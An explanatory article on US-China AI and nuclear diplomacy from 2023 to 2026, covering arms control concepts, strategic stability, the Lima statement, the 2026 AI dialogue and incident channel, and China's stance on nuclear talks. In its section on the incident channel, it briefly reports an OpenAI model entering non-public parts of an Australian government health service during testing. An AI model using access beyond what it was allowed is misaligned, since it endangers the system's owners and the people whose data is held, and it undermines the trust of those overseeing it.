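# Arms control and the US-China AI relationship: can AI be discussed where nuclear weapons cannot, and do the nuclear treaties carry over?

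## Arms control, strategic stability and AI: the basic concepts

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. The United States signed nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, over several decades. It has no bilateral nuclear arms treaty with China, and the two countries hardly spoke about nuclear weapons for most of 2024 to 2026. Their officials last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China chose not to follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Yet the two governments held official talks on artificial intelligence in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to a new AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

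China and the United States agreed to discuss AI when they would not discuss nuclear warheads. That difference has since narrowed. During 2026 Chinese and American officials met quietly about American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. On 19 November China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, though their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals.

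The question matters because nuclear arms control is failing. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that nuclear risk reduction might "piggyback" on the diplomatic momentum around AI. That would be an opportunity if AI is inherently easier to discuss. But the AI talks may have come easily only because neither side has yet asked the other to give anything up, in which case they are weak evidence of how a negotiation over limits would go. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what kind of agreement is under discussion and which part of AI it covers.

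### Arms control, confidence-building and non-proliferation

The most widely used account of arms control comes from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, quoted in Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). They held that enemies, even while preparing to fight, share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in holding down the cost and risk of the arms competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes. On this view, arms control is a branch of military strategy and does not require friendship. Donald Brennan, writing in the same year, added the useful test that controls should reduce the dangers of existing weapons policy by more than the new risks they introduce.

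A limit on missiles is the simplest example of arms control. In the 1972 Interim Agreement (text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, NTI), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July that year. Both governments accepted a freeze that left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Each side could add submarine launch tubes, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only by dismantling older launchers.

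A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting what they may own. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, it was a teletype line with its American end in the Pentagon, and both governments preferred text because leaders could read it carefully before answering. They used the line almost two dozen times during the Six Day War of 1967, including to explain American fleet movements that Moscow might have thought hostile.

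Kennedy's *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963) called the hotline a "limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". Most specialists would now put a hotline in a separate category. The narrower usage is better here because it distinguishes a promise to talk from a promise to stop building. Lonergan (2026) makes the same distinction in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. She classes the new AI dialogue as confidence-building because it doesn't restrain either country's AI development, doesn't change the balance of AI power, and has no enforcement or verification (the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement).

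Non-proliferation means keeping a technology from spreading to states or groups that do not yet have it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China and the United States, and commits all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Two rivals can share an interest in keeping weapons from a third party, even though each wants the other to give up more when they negotiate limits on their own arsenals.

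That logic has already appeared in the AI talks. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets the remark as a shift from direct military competition to a threat that both governments can accept as shared. Even if such an agreement succeeded, we would learn very little from it about whether either country would accept a limit on itself.

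### Strategic stability

Much of nuclear arms control aims at strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race to build more weapons (arms-race stability). The idea came out of American fears of surprise attack in the 1950s. Schelling recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that a government committee in 1957 grasped the central point, that a threat to retaliate deters only if the retaliating force can survive an attack meant to destroy it. American forces at the time were not certain to survive such an attack.

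Suppose two hostile states are in a crisis that might turn into war, and each could survive the other's worst attack and still devastate the attacker, perhaps because its missiles are on submarines. Neither gains by firing first, so each can wait, check a doubtful radar signal and keep negotiating.

Now suppose neither force would survive an attack. Each side could disarm the other by firing first, and risks losing everything if it waits. A may not want war, but it knows that B faces the same choice, and B's fear of A gives A a reason to fear B. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

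If A's missiles are safe from attack and B's are not, B has a reason to launch at the first alarm, before it loses its missiles. B's vulnerability therefore makes A less safe too. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, told senators he was pleased that the Soviets were developing invulnerable forces. According to Schelling, the senators saw the sense in this.

The design of weapons can move two states from one case to another, as a hypothetical example shows. Each side has 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, A must fire all its missiles to attack every one of B's silos. About 20 of B's missiles survive and A has none left. With three warheads per missile, A can send two warheads at every silo by firing 67 missiles, which leaves it 33 in reserve. Each silo has a 4 per cent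 chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving both warheads, so B keeps about four missiles. The two sides start with equal numbers of missiles in both versions, but the attacker ends up with more than the defender only in the second. This is the reasoning behind the Obama administration's policy of putting a single warhead on each land-based missile, an example that James Acton discusses in his chapter of the same volume.

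Coming out ahead may still be worthless, because B's four missiles carry twelve warheads. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that "if retaliation is accepted no victory is worth it". Such calculations also leave out many factors. Acton points to emotion, bad advice and misperception, which could push a leader to strike early. Cold War modellers tended to neglect these, partly because they could not quantify them.

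Arms-race stability depends on the same calculation, repeated over years. If B finds that a strike would now leave it four missiles where it once had 20, B will want to build more or hide them better. A sees the new missiles and has to guess what they are for. Missile defences can set off the same cycle, since defences too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. Schelling traces the US-Soviet treaty restricting such defences to this argument.

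In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a definition, under which strategic stability exists when no country has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons (Trenin, 2019, *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*). But there has never been full agreement on the term. Acton notes that people also use it to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers or, more loosely, peaceful relations in general. Many of the Chinese writers he cites treat balance and symmetry as integral to the concept, so they doubt that the classic version applies to China and a much stronger United States.

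Xi Jinping and Donald Trump further complicated the term at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, when they adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" for the US-China relationship as a whole. The official Chinese explanation, reproduced in Beijing Review (2026), has four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and an expectable peace. None of them mentions nuclear forces. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they do not share even this broader meaning. The White House tied the phrase to "fairness and reciprocity" and to trade, while China's foreign minister tied it to respect for China's "core interests", Taiwan above all.

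An event can threaten strategic stability in one sense without affecting it in the other. An American arms sale to Taiwan could be among the gravest threats to strategic stability in Beijing's diplomatic sense, but it does not affect stability in the nuclear sense unless it changes somebody's incentive to strike first.

### Frontier models, compute and open weights

The AI systems at the centre of the talks are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers run a training process that adjusts these numbers automatically, using huge quantities of text and other data, until the model performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today, which makes it difficult to write a lasting definition into a treaty.

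Compute is the computing power that developers need to train a model and then run it for users. In practice, this means advanced chips and the electricity to run them. Compute is the most tangible ingredient of AI, so governments find it the easiest to control. In May 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by around ten Chinese companies, with a cap of 75,000 chips each, while Washington kept broader restrictions on the most advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. The approval did not settle the matter, because Beijing objected to the conditions, which included routing the chips through the United States for testing.

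Weights are much harder to control. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse a customer or cut one off, but it permanently loses that power once it publishes them, because nobody can recall the copies. Chinese companies have made open models a large part of their strategy, and Fudan University describes developers around the world building on them because they perform well at little or no cost. Open weights also weaken the comparison with nuclear weapons. A state that steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, but a group that downloads a model needs only chips, and far fewer than the developer used to train it.

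Governments treat AI as a security matter partly because they expect military advantage from it. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous movement and routine back-office work among the military uses. China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Governments also fear what others might do with AI. In one scenario raised around the May 2026 summit, criminals or terrorists use frontier models to disrupt the global financial system. China's leadership also regards AI as a possible danger to the security of the regime and the party, a worry that Washington does not share.

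### Three things that "discussing AI" can mean

Diplomats and journalists use "AI talks" to refer to at least three subjects, and an agreement on one does not necessarily cover the others.

**AI inside nuclear command** covers software that helps to detect an attack, advises leaders or transmits their orders. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch missiles on their own, though they have not formally committed to renouncing them. Harder cases arise earlier in the process, such as when AI helps to detect an attack. If a president ordered a launch because of an AI system's false warning, a human would still have made the decision, but the launch would be a mistake.

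Other military uses of AI include drones, target selection, intelligence and logistics. Armed forces have already used AI for some of these in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. They have the most to lose from limits in this area because they are still learning what the tools can do.

**The development of frontier models in general.** This covers what companies build, how they test it and who can get access to it. The dialogue of September 2026 belongs mostly under this heading. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Washington calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, because "super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's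 official term for all AI, whatever its capability, since September 2026. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese state news agency's bulletin on the agreement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), used "artificial intelligence".

The three overlap because AI is a general-purpose technology. A company can train a model for office work and then sell it to an army, whose analysts use it to choose targets. A system unconnected to nuclear command could still upset strategic stability. If software became good enough at finding submarines, the missiles they carry, which are meant to survive a first strike, might no longer do so.

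## What the United States and China have discussed since 2023

In November 2023, Chinese and US officials met to discuss nuclear arms control and non-proliferation. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden also held a summit that month at Woodside, near San Francisco. Their discussion of AI there led to the first official talks on the subject between the two countries, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

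Six months later, only the AI talks were continuing. On 14 May 2024, Chinese and American delegations met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. The next day Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a Senate committee that China had declined a second nuclear meeting and had given no "substantive response" to what the Americans proposed at the first. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported both events in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

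### Nuclear talks from 2023 to October 2026

The United States had proposed in November 2023 that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to keep their space operations from interfering with each other. None of these confidence-building measures would have capped China's arsenal, yet China turned down further talks on nuclear weapons in the same spring that it accepted talks on AI. That counts against the idea that the AI talks went ahead only because nobody was asking for concessions, since the nuclear proposals would have required little of China either.

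Beijing's stated objection was to American arms transfers to Taiwan, not to the content of the proposals. China also had its own proposal on no-first-use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked about it, Jenkins said that she knew of it but that several parts of the US government would have to consider it together. She also questioned how such a policy fitted with China's build-up. As of May 2024, neither government had taken up what the other had proposed.

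Washington most wanted to discuss China's nuclear build-up. RSIS, using estimates from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, puts China's stockpile at about 350 warheads in 2021, 410 in 2023 and 500 in January 2024. The Pentagon expected it to reach 1,000 by 2030. American officials worried about the trend, but the United States still had 3,708 warheads, more than seven times as many as China.

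China refused to hold a dedicated set of talks on nuclear weapons, but ministers could still raise the subject, even in 2024. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Singapore on 31 May, and American officials confirmed that nuclear concerns were on the agenda.

China's absence became more important when New START expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits while Russia and the United States worked out a replacement. Trump declined, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. At the start of December, the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

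In 2026, the two governments had a nuclear accusation to discuss. American officials say that China set off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with the force of ten tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons, but the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size. If the event was a nuclear test, China violated the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The treaty has 188 signatories but has not entered into force.

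On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states discuss ways to monitor test sites and detect very small explosions. On 24 September American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had been quietly meeting the Chinese. CNN reported on 6 October that the Trump administration had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites, and that China had suggested reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories. Three days later senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed any visits.

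It is unclear how far these conversations went. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they covered China's growing arsenal as well as the alleged test. If that is right, China was discussing its arsenal in private by September, and the claim that it would not do so was out of date before the November summit. But the officials had an interest in showing that their pressure was working, and the Arms Control Association's later summary mentions only the test allegation.

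The public exchanges were less friendly. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated the accusation at an event at the United Nations and argued that the test ban's monitoring system could not establish whether states were keeping to the zero-yield standard. In its announcement of the event, the US mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Several diplomatic observers described Yeaw's presentation as "confrontational".

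That same week, Chinese and American officials met in New York with their French, British and Russian counterparts. These five NPT nuclear-weapon states have met occasionally and informally since 2010 to explain their nuclear doctrines to one another, in what is known as the P5 process. France, the current chair, had wanted the group to discuss risk reduction, a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons, and strategic stability. None of the five governments has described what happened. The P5 process has produced no limits on nuclear weapons, but China was discussing those weapons with the United States in at least one official forum a month before the Shenzhen summit.

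### Geneva and Lima: the first AI talks

Expectations were low for the first AI meeting, in Geneva. Mid-level officials attended, and neither government promised results. According to the US National Security Council's summary, the two sides discussed their "respective approaches to AI safety and risk management" and the Americans raised concerns about Chinese "misuse" of AI. In its own summary, China stressed its "stern stance" on American restrictions, which RSIS takes to mean export controls. China kept talking about AI despite the grievances on both sides.

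The United States also wanted China to promise that humans would always control nuclear weapons. It had made that commitment alone in 2022, and on 2 May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. On 13 May, an American spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command would be a priority in Geneva.

China accepted a version of the idea six months later. On 16 November 2024, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI.

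The Lima statement concerns both AI and nuclear weapons, and the two governments reached it when China would not hold nuclear talks. It is therefore some evidence that talks about AI can address nuclear risk. But it required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war. The statement has no provision for checking compliance, and it covers only the final decision to use a nuclear weapon, not earlier steps such as detecting an attack.

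RSIS had recommended this subject in May 2024 and warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. After Lima, eighteen months passed before the two countries agreed to talk again, but it was Trump who revived the idea.

### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke broadly of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Scott Bessent had described a narrower purpose, a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two purposes are compatible, but they would need different officials and agendas.

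The next known discussion was part of trade negotiations. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The agenda covered tariffs and critical minerals as well as AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent said the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

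The State Department's arms control officials had led the nuclear effort, but the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy handled AI in 2026. They already met regularly about tariffs, so adding AI to the agenda took little extra effort. But because the same officials handle both subjects, a quarrel over trade could interrupt the AI talks.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on the last night, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday, 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both accounts. The two passages are similar enough to suggest that officials worked from an agreed text.

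| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
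| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are slight. China did not adopt the American term in its own documents, whatever the two leaders agreed about the name. The American wording is slightly more flexible on timing because it says "by" November rather than "in" November, which allows for an earlier meeting.

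The phrase "next exchange" implies an earlier one, most likely at the New York trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had called the AI discussions there "dialogues". If both governments count those discussions as the first exchange, the SI Dialogue may be less of a standing institution than its name suggests.

The governments were further apart on where the dialogue should lead. On 28 September Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI and wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also quotes him rejecting any "globalist scheme of control".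 Trump said at the time of the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

These are disagreements about goals, and the United States and China can keep exchanging views despite them. To negotiate limits, however, they would have to settle whether other countries or the UN had any part in the talks.

At the September 2026 summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. The United States had asked China for a crisis hotline in November 2023 and received no substantive answer. Beijing's willingness to move on military crisis communications as well as AI bears on the comparison with nuclear weapons.

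### The incident channel

The channel for alerts about serious AI incidents is, at least on paper, the most practical result of the AI track. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone".

The AI channel is less clearly defined than the hotline to which it has been compared. When Washington and Moscow agreed to their hotline in 1963, they settled what equipment it would use and where its terminals would be. Neither the United States nor China has publicly named an office or an official to staff the AI channel. They have not said what counts as an incident or what a government should do when it receives a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the Shenzhen summit.

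An incident in June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the United States might have had to warn Beijing that an American company's software had entered a Chinese government system by accident, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that it was an accident. An early warning could have stopped Chinese officials from treating the intrusion as espionage. But the United States would also have been admitting to the intrusion, and without an agreed threshold for reporting, American officials would have had an incentive to decide that the incident was too small to report.

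Christopher LaRoche similarly argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that even these could fail because of distrust.

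### AI at the Shenzhen summit

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during that year's Asia-Pacific summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive" relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Xinhua's Russian-language account, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said the two countries should step up contact and coordination on AI, guard against its risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported.

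The next day Bessent gave a more definite account, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He listed this among the main achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

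If both governments hold to this, it would go well beyond Lima by covering conventional war. But Bessent's wording varies in ways that would matter in a treaty. "Any military decisions" could include a drone choosing its own route. "Major military actions" might exclude every individual strike and cover only the start of a campaign. Later in the same interview, he spoke of involving a human before the launch of any "major military operation", which is closer to the narrow reading.

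The human role is also weaker than it was in Lima, where the leaders spoke of human *control*. An officer who approves a hundred machine-selected targets in an hour is involved in those decisions but can hardly be said to control them. Xi did speak of human control in Shenzhen, but he was referring to AI in general and did not single out weapons. Bessent described an agreement between the two presidents, while Xinhua reported human control as something Xi said to Trump, though this may only be a difference in drafting. Until the two governments publish a common text, it is safer to treat the military pledge as an American account of what the leaders agreed.

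It is uncertain whether the new AI dialogue held a formal session in November as planned. The two governments had not announced a date by 17 November, a week after Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected it to cover model testing and ways of keeping human judgement in command, but China's public summary did not list these topics. The governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. No separate session between officials had been publicly reported by the end of the month.

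In the same week, on 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no contradiction with the agreement on military decisions, which he argued had "nothing to do with competition". Three days after the new restrictions, Xi was still willing to discuss AI with Trump.

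### The nuclear declaration in Shenzhen

Putin joined Xi and Trump later that day for the first meeting between the leaders of the three countries. It lasted about 80 minutes and produced a short joint declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. Three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeated the old formula that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not mention AI.

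The following day, Trump called this a "first-of-its-kind" declaration, as quoted in Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026). The format was new, but Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in 1985. All five NPT nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and said they wanted progress towards "the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons". The Shenzhen declaration doesn't include that goal, so it is weaker on disarmament than the 2022 statement.

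The new element is China's promise to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia alone. The leaders set no date for the talks and did not say who would attend or which risks they would discuss. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, thought Beijing had wanted to steer the meeting away from specifics. Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026), who quote her in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*, found more symbolism than substance in the three governments' accounts.

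On 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the meeting could become a starting point but that there was no reason to expect formal negotiations soon, either with the United States alone or among the three countries. His remarks, reported in Sputnik's *俄副外長：核軍控對話近期不會重啓* (2026), are difficult to reconcile with a declaration his president had approved the day before, which said that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue". Perhaps Ryabkov was distinguishing an exchange about risks from a negotiation over weapons. If so, the promised dialogue is closer to confidence-building than to arms control.

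There are better reasons to think China's position has shifted. Xi repeated that the world should eventually prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons, which is standard Chinese policy. But the Arms Control Association noticed that his published statement left out China's usual condition, that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their own arsenals. One omission is weak evidence, since Xi may have wanted a short and cordial statement.

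Trump's account suggests that the condition still stands. He told Fox News that morning that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese reply was "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" By the 2024 estimates, a literal cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still more than China is likely to have in 2030. Trump called it "a hard thing to do". His paraphrase may not be reliable, but if it is roughly right, the two governments have at least begun to tell each other their terms.

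Since the nuclear meeting of November 2023, official talks on AI have come sooner than talks on nuclear weapons and have gone further in stated commitments. They have produced the Lima statement, an agreement to set up an incident channel and, according to Bessent, a pledge about military decisions in general. Neither set of talks has yet limited what either country may build or deploy. Further nuclear talks are no longer ruled out, but the two countries have not set a date for them. Xi and Trump expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

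## The view that AI can be discussed where nuclear weapons cannot

As Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026, Marion Messmer argued that AI could give him and Xi a way to discuss nuclear danger without discussing their arsenals. China had already ruled out any discussion of its growing stockpile, she wrote in *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), a commentary for the London research institute Chatham House. But she wrote that either government could share its assessment of new military systems, especially those using AI, and explain how it feared they might lead to nuclear escalation. The other could then comment on or correct the assessment.

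Suppose American analysts believe that Chinese software for sorting radar data would pass a false alarm straight to commanders. They tell their Chinese counterparts, who reply that two officers check every alarm against a second sensor. The Americans now have one less reason to fear a mistaken launch, and neither side has had to discuss warhead numbers. Messmer thought exchanges like this could be a first step towards a dialogue on strategic stability. Part of her premise is now out of date because China promised in November to discuss nuclear risks, but that promise did not cover the size of its arsenal.

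Researchers at Perry World House go further and suggest that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for agreement than other AI questions or other nuclear questions. They also think that people overstate two common objections. The first is that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to last. They reply that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could shape practices that will take years to settle. The second is that private companies build AI, which complicates any deal between governments. But because of those commercial origins, some standards and testing methods are already public, and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. The point about slow absorption is more persuasive for nuclear command, where armed forces keep equipment for decades, than for cyber operations, where an operator could switch to a new model within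 weeks.

Two former American officials, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, make a simpler case. Hass helped to run Xi's previous state visit to Washington, and Edelman worked on technology policy in government. Both have spent seven years in a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts and former officials) on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast, Edelman said the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He compared it to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow discussed security despite their hostility. Hass called the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China "shambolic", because the two sides had arrived with different expectations. He concluded that diplomats should agree on an agenda beforehand, and did not consider the subject hopeless.

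### Why China has refused nuclear talks

China's reluctance is much older than its recent complaints about Taiwan. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) argues that the standard theory of arms control came out of US-Soviet experience and does not fit a country that was always the weaker party. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the history in a shorter essay, *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and the Soviet Union did so in 1969. Chinese leaders came to believe that the superpowers restricted nuclear testing only after they had done enough themselves. When China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Wu explains that because of this history, Beijing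 puts building a force that can retaliate ahead of reassuring its rivals.

Chinese officials most often cite the small size of their arsenal as the reason for not joining nuclear disarmament talks. On 16 October 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the scale of America's or Russia's. Mao said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament negotiations at this stage, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) estimates that China has 620 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each. The larger totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) counts 12,187 warheads worldwide, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Without the retired warheads,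 the United States still has roughly six times as many as China.

There is no comparable ratio for AI. Lonergan reports that Bessent has described the United States and China as the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", and a government in second place has less reason to say that the subject does not concern it. China might still object to a limit on AI that froze an American lead, but this hasn't come up yet because the current dialogue involves no limits.

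The difference in numbers gives China a good reason to refuse a cap on warheads, but not to refuse the hotline and launch notifications that Washington proposed in 2023. Wu admits that this second refusal has puzzled many observers. His explanation is that Chinese strategists will not see risk reduction as a shared interest until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. They doubt this because the United States keeps improving its missile defences and the weapons it could use against Chinese launchers.

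China also says that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* lists this among Beijing's established positions, and Mao repeated in October that Washington has a "special and priority" responsibility to disarm. Xi left the condition out of his statement in Shenzhen, though Trump said the Chinese still raised it in private. China has made no equivalent demand about AI. It objects strongly to American chip controls but has not insisted that Washington lift them before the two sides talk.

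China uses its no-first-use policy partly as a reason to refuse nuclear talks and partly as a rival proposal. Its November 2025 arms control white paper, which China Daily published in English, describes the country's nuclear policy as the "most stable, consistent and predictable" of any nuclear-weapon state. By that reasoning, China has already done its share to reduce the danger, and the United States should now make the same pledge. Washington has not accepted that argument, so each government comes to nuclear talks with a long-standing position that the other rejects.

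Their declared positions on AI are much closer. The same white paper states that military AI systems "must remain under human control at all times", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. The United States had already promised human control over its nuclear weapons. Neither government has a doctrine that requires its diplomats to refuse to discuss AI.

Secrecy matters more to China than to the United States because a small force meant only for retaliation needs to be hard to find. Suppose a country hides 100 missiles among 300 identical silos, and its enemy can use 100 warheads against them, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the enemy knows which silos are full, about 20 missiles survive. If it has to guess, only about a third of its warheads will be aimed at full silos, and about 73 missiles survive. Declaring exactly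 where its missiles are could therefore deprive the weaker country of most of its ability to retaliate.

This is why Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, suggests that greater openness would not necessarily be a good sign. If China stopped hiding its arsenal, it might be moving away from a defensive posture. On this reading, secrecy and no-first-use support each other, and Beijing sees American requests for transparency as requests to make its missiles easier to hit.

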